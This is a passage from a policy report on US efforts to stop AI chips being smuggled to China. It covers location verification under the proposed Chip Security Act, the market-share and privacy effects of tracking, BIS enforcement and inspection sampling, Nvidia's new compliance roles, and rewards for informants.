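The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and asked it to explain the H20's alleged security risks and supply supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). A translation of the notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

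Despite Nvidia's denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies by 12 August, discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

The regulator therefore cited proposals that had not become law as grounds for suspecting a chip already on sale. A careful design might not have prevented that suspicion. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, because both make foreign customers trust its products less.

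### Did fear of tracking cost Nvidia the Chinese market?

Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to research firm IDC's figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

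These five Chinese suppliers together had 47%. Other companies, some of them Chinese, had the remaining 19%, so domestic makers' total share was between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts it above 50%.

Estimates of Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market vary widely. The research firm Bernstein put it at about 40% in 2025 and expected it to fall to around 8% in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC's figure is 34%, but IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included restricted models such as the B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). It is therefore unclear how much smuggling affects IDC's figure.

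Most of Nvidia's decline in China has other explanations. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before export controls began in 2022. By Bernstein's estimate, it had lost more than half of that share by 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. During those years the US barred Nvidia's best products from China and, for a few months in 2025, even the H20.

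Beijing has also promoted local chips and required companies to get approval before importing Nvidia chips that comply with US rules. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists both policies and Washington's restrictions as reasons for the decline in Nvidia's share, but does not mention tracking.

Chinese buyers' behaviour also suggests that their fear of tracking is limited. They have paid more than five times the American price for smuggled B300 servers, and few companies would do that if they seriously expected Washington to switch the servers off. C4ADS also traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, which is small-scale evidence that the security warnings did not deter every sensitive buyer.

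Fear of tracking may have mattered more in government purchasing, where the guidance was strongest. But that fear is hard to separate from industrial policy, since warnings about American backdoors also help Huawei. Beijing would have had reason to promote domestic chips even if nobody in Congress had proposed location checks.

The industry worries mainly about buyers outside China, so China's market is also a poor test of that concern. A company in Germany that can already buy Nvidia chips freely would gain little from tracking and might resent it. A company in Malaysia, which now needs a US licence unless an exemption applies, might welcome a location check that made approval easier. There are no good figures on how many customers in either position would switch suppliers.

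Switching to Chinese chips may become easier. ABC News reports that Huawei's newest Ascend chips are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, though demand in China still exceeds supply. While that shortage lasts, Huawei will have few chips to spare for customers abroad.

### What location data reveals

A single location reading reveals little about a customer, but a complete register of chips could show how much computing power each company had, where it was expanding and how quickly. If the register showed 20,000 new chips near a small town, a competitor could learn about a data centre before its owner announced it. Similar data could help a foreign intelligence service find military computers.

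The CAIS Action Fund says a timing check would place a chip within about 50 miles. Near a large city, that area could contain dozens of data centres, but in a remote region it might contain only one, which someone could identify from a map.

The organisation also notes that chip operators already collect more sensitive data, such as power use, which could reveal when a company trains its models. It argues that companies that accept such monitoring for commercial reasons should accept a location check for national security. This shows that a location check would be less intrusive by comparison, but customers who choose to share data to prevent breakdowns have not agreed to share it for export enforcement.

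Under the bill, companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Fleet Intelligence may give customers more control. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that enrolling does not automatically share location data with Nvidia or US authorities. But Nvidia also intends the tool for BIS audits, so the government would see some of the data. American courts can also order American companies to hand over records, which may worry a foreign customer even without an automatic feed.

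### Safer designs and what they give up

Supporters of location checks say that design choices can greatly reduce these risks. Each choice also has a cost.

**Open-source agents.** An agent is the small program on the server that handles the check. If its code is public, customers can confirm that it does not read their data or accept hidden commands. They also need to know that the version they install matches the published code, and the chip's firmware may still be secret. Smugglers can study the code too, and an owner can change it, so the check has to rely on the chip's signature and the landmark's timing rather than on the agent being unaltered.

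**A third-party operator.** If an independent organisation ran the landmark servers, as CSET recommends, neither Nvidia nor the US government would need to see the results routinely. The operator could store only chip numbers and rough locations, while sellers kept the customers' names. A hacker would then have to break into both the operator and the seller to connect a company to its chips. But investigators would also find it harder to spot patterns, such as several shell companies losing chips in the same week. The operator's home country would matter too, because foreign customers might fear that an American operator would have to obey US courts, while BIS might not trust one based elsewhere.

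The system could record only a coarse location, such as a country or a large region. This would protect customers' privacy and still show that a chip was not in Shenzhen, but it would miss shorter moves. A 50-mile circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so a chip could cross a border without triggering an alert. Investigators would also have a larger area to search for a missing chip.

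Building chips without a disabling function removes the most dangerous key and the risk that a mistaken command shuts down a hospital. Including the function but leaving it switched off would be less safe, because an attacker might find a way to activate it. Customers would also need control over later updates, since a chipmaker could otherwise add the function after the sale. But without the function, a smuggled chip would keep working at full speed even if officials knew exactly where it was.

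## Who acts when a chip goes missing?

When a chip stops responding to location checks, the seller has to report it, BIS has to open an inquiry, and a foreign government usually has to allow a visit before American officials can punish anyone. In the Megaspeed case, 17 months passed between the American inspection and the company's blacklisting, a delay that faster detection would not have shortened.

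### From a failed check to a report

Suppose a data centre in Johor has 1,000 registered chips, and 50 of them stop responding on a Monday. If the system checks daily and waits for three failures, it raises an alert on Wednesday. The seller then calls the data centre, and the manager says the chips are away for repair, which will often be true.

The seller has little reason to investigate further. US exporters can disclose their own violations to BIS voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty, but a customer's chips going silent does not show that the seller broke the law. Reporting a good customer may mean losing it. Asking more questions could also give the seller "knowledge" of diversion, which would make further sales illegal. The seller can't safely ignore obvious warning signs, but it can accept a plausible story about repairs. The Chip Security Act would replace this discretion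 with a duty to report.

### What BIS has to work with

Any report goes to BIS, which also polices exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which is less than the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors in the Supermicro case say went to China in a few weeks. Avellar expects that even this budget would not fully close the gap in resources, and also blames outdated technology.

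In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In the early 2020s the agency carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which officials confirm that a foreign buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. Visiting 400 foreign data centres twice a year would require 800 visits, which would take up more than half of that capacity.

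Avellar suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work. No such scheme exists yet, and any scheme would have to keep companies from choosing lenient auditors. Prosecutors allege that a Supermicro manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and charging exporters for them.

### Getting through the door

BIS agents have no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore. They inspected Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officers in June 2025, but the United States seems to have cooperated less in return. Singapore asked for American help with its own investigation that September and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

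A government can also refuse a visit or keep postponing it. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents the visit for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes the company harder to supply. After another 60 days, BIS can move to put the company on the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the visit, but 120 days is also plenty of time to move the chips elsewhere.

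The seller can send inspectors, but they depend on the customer's goodwill. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed after visits to its data centres, where Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine certain boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A sales contract could give Nvidia the right to open any box, so that a refusal would itself be a breach worth reporting.

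### Checking 60 chips

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. If 5% of a site's chips are gone, a chip chosen at random from the records has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that all of 60 such chips are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95.4%

The result is almost the same for a site with 1,000 chips as for one with 50,000. It depends much more on the share of chips that are missing.

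| Share of chips missing | Chance that checking 60 finds at least one missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 20% | Over 99.99% | 14 |

These figures assume that each check is independent, but smugglers tend to take whole servers. Inspecting all 64 chips in eight servers would therefore count as little more than eight checks, and the chance of finding a gap would fall to about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Checking one chip in each of 60 servers would be much better.

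The inspector also has to choose the 60 chips from the seller's list of serial numbers, because a sample taken from the racks can't include a missing chip.

A missing chip is a reason to ask questions, not proof of smuggling. If an honest data centre had 1% of its chips away for repair, a check of 60 random chips would find at least one missing 45% of the time. The inspector would need to see the repair records and call the workshop.

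The visit has to be a surprise, as Rehman argues, because an owner with two weeks' notice could bring diverted chips back for the day, prepare false repair records or coach the staff. But if a foreign government has to approve the visit, an official there could warn the owner. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes demand access at 24 hours' notice because states have agreed to it in advance. The United States could negotiate similar agreements with the main importing countries, perhaps in return for easier licences.

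The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show that counting boxes isn't enough either. Each selected chip has to sign a fresh challenge to prove its identity, with the server's outside connection cut so that a chip elsewhere can't sign in its place. With the right equipment, a small team could probably test 60 chips in a day or two.

### Penalties, blacklists and prosecutions

If inspectors find chips missing, American prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation of export controls. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, ban a company from receiving American exports or put it on the Entity List. Fines and prison terms deter only people whom American or allied courts can reach. Blacklisting can also hurt companies beyond those courts' reach, but a shell company can evade it by reopening under another name.

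In a joint statement of 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. They also said that penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The penalty figure covers all kinds of goods, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase.

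The Megaspeed case shows how slowly these powers can work even when officials suspect a company early. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, but BIS did not blacklist the company until November 2026, and prosecutors had announced no charges by 5 December.

In the meantime, Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A seller's own blacklist does not bind other suppliers, who may not know about it. BIS could have closed much of this gap in 2025, without proving a crime, by sending Nvidia and the server makers a formal letter requiring a licence to supply Megaspeed.

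The delay has competing explanations. Public Trust Tracker cites unnamed sources saying that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Such pauses are common when prosecutors want to protect a criminal case, but they can leave a suspect company free to trade for a year or more. An unnamed Commerce official also alleged that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. The staff declined a meeting, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

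A more serious allegation is that senior officials blocked investigations. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who said that cases "died inside Commerce", so the department's investigators turned to the FBI. Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively, and the joint statement credits Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with excellent work on Megaspeed. The Senate Banking Committee has subpoenaed Lutnick, who has agreed to testify in public on 17 December (Carter, 2026, *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick*).

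If the allegations are true, more alerts would not have helped much, because the investigators already had cases they could not pursue. Automatic records would still make it harder to bury a case, because an inspector general or a congressional committee could compare the number of chips companies reported missing with the number of inquiries BIS opened.

### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Nvidia is often better placed than BIS to notice a problem because it knows its distributors, and it can refuse to supply them. But by October 2026 US officials had seen gaps in its due diligence, according to Dent, and Taiwanese prosecutors had accused one of its managers of releasing chips to smugglers.

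On 17 November Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the committee of three directors, which will meet at least four times a year and hire outside experts. Nvidia said its existing national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee, and to the interim chief executive on daily operations.

Huang returned as chief executive six days later. On 30 November the company announced three senior roles:

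- A chief compliance officer, whom Nvidia was still looking for outside the company, will oversee export controls and report to both Huang and the board.
- A chief security officer will report to Huang.
- A vice president of global intelligence and national security, also reporting to Huang, will lead a team with experience in government.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026) reports that under an earlier plan, the compliance chief would have reported through a committee. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told Reuters that reporting to both the chief executive and the board is normal. Balfour thinks what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, called the role "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive".

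Busenbark's verdict is early, since Nvidia had not yet filled the post. But Balfour's question matters in practice. If 5,000 chips belonging to one of Nvidia's largest customers stopped responding near the end of a quarter, the compliance officer might have to report the customer against the chief executive's wishes. That would be easier if only the board could dismiss the officer. A legal duty to report would also help, because the officer could say that the company had no choice.

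### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce more time and choice than the version its sponsors introduced in May 2025.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A "chip security mechanism" within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year, after public consultation |
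| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If the study finds any appropriate | Commerce must require them within two years | Commerce may require them within two years |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027. The study could take until December 2028, and any stronger mechanism could take until December 2030. By then, smugglers could have moved several more generations of chips. But these are the latest dates the bill would allow, and Rehman urges people to press Commerce to act sooner.

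Facility inspections, company attestations and location pings would all be acceptable mechanisms under the Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They differ greatly in how useful they are against smuggling. An attestation is a signed promise, and a defendant in the Thailand case allegedly signed one for servers that the group planned to send to China. Commerce would decide which mechanism to require, so the Act could lead to daily checks of every exported chip or to little more than extra paperwork.

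The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible at the time. An exporter could use these qualifications to argue for a weaker rule. The requirement covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as the first export, so it would still apply if a data centre in Johor sold its servers to another Malaysian company.

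The reporting duty would require someone to tell BIS whenever a mechanism "fail[s] to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. The 50 silent chips in Johor would meet that test even if nobody had evidence of smuggling. Under the earlier approach, a company would report only when it had credible information about diversion or tampering, and a company that didn't investigate would seldom have any.

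The duty allows "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism before reporting, and Commerce would have to decide how long that is. If it allowed only a few days, BIS would receive many reports about broken cables and chips under repair. A 60-day period would produce far fewer reports but give a smuggler two months to move the chips and close the company. Commerce could set a short period for large groups of chips that go silent together and a longer one for single failures.

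The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip it covers. Rehman thinks Commerce should be required to keep one. Without such a record, BIS would learn that a chip had stopped reporting but would have to ask the seller where it was supposed to be.

### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. House and Senate leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, but they have not released the final text. Faisal cites a Bloomberg report that they could release it within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and the president sign it. Until the text appears, it is unclear how closely the final provision will follow the March version.

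The Act has reached this stage alongside two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In July senators put all three in a package of amendments to their defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the senator's office reposted. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

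The effort has bipartisan support, led in the Senate by Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said agreement was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed.

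The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups oppose the Act. Beijing objected to all three bills in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia has softened its position. In its 30 November announcement, it said it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling and supported a law to back the new remote-access rule, but it did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

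A similar bill, the Gain AI Act, failed at this stage a year earlier, when Nvidia, with support from the White House, persuaded lawmakers to drop it from the 2025 defence bill. Nvidia has much less influence in Congress after the Megaspeed affair, so the current bills have better prospects, but lawmakers could still remove or weaken them before the final vote.

### Paying people to report

Smuggling on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case requires many people to repack the real servers, set up dummy servers and arrange the shipping. Any of them could tell investigators where the chips went, which investigators can't learn from a failed location check.

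The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Republican senator Mike Rounds and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that the government collected as a result of their reports, and would protect employees from retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, already pays rewards in the same range. If a distributor paid a $20 million fine, the informant would receive $2 million to $6 million, far more than a warehouse manager would probably earn from keeping quiet.

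Rewards for informants need no new hardware and would work for older chips that have no location function. They would also help in cases that a location check misses, such as a data centre that secretly serves a Chinese developer. Their main weakness is that the government has to collect a fine before it can pay the informant. A tip about a shell company with no assets might lead investigators to hundreds of servers and earn the informant nothing, unless Congress also allowed rewards based on the value of seized chips.

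Informants are also least likely to come forward in China, where the chips end up. An engineer in Shenzhen who reported an employer to the US government would risk prosecution there. Tips would therefore come mostly from people working for sellers, shippers and data centres in other countries, often before the chips reached China, when investigators could still stop them.

Location checks and rewards work well together. An alert shows BIS which chips are missing and when they disappeared, and a tip can identify who took them. BIS could also use each to test the other, by giving priority to tips about companies whose chips had recently stopped responding to location checks. But it would need more investigators to follow up on both.
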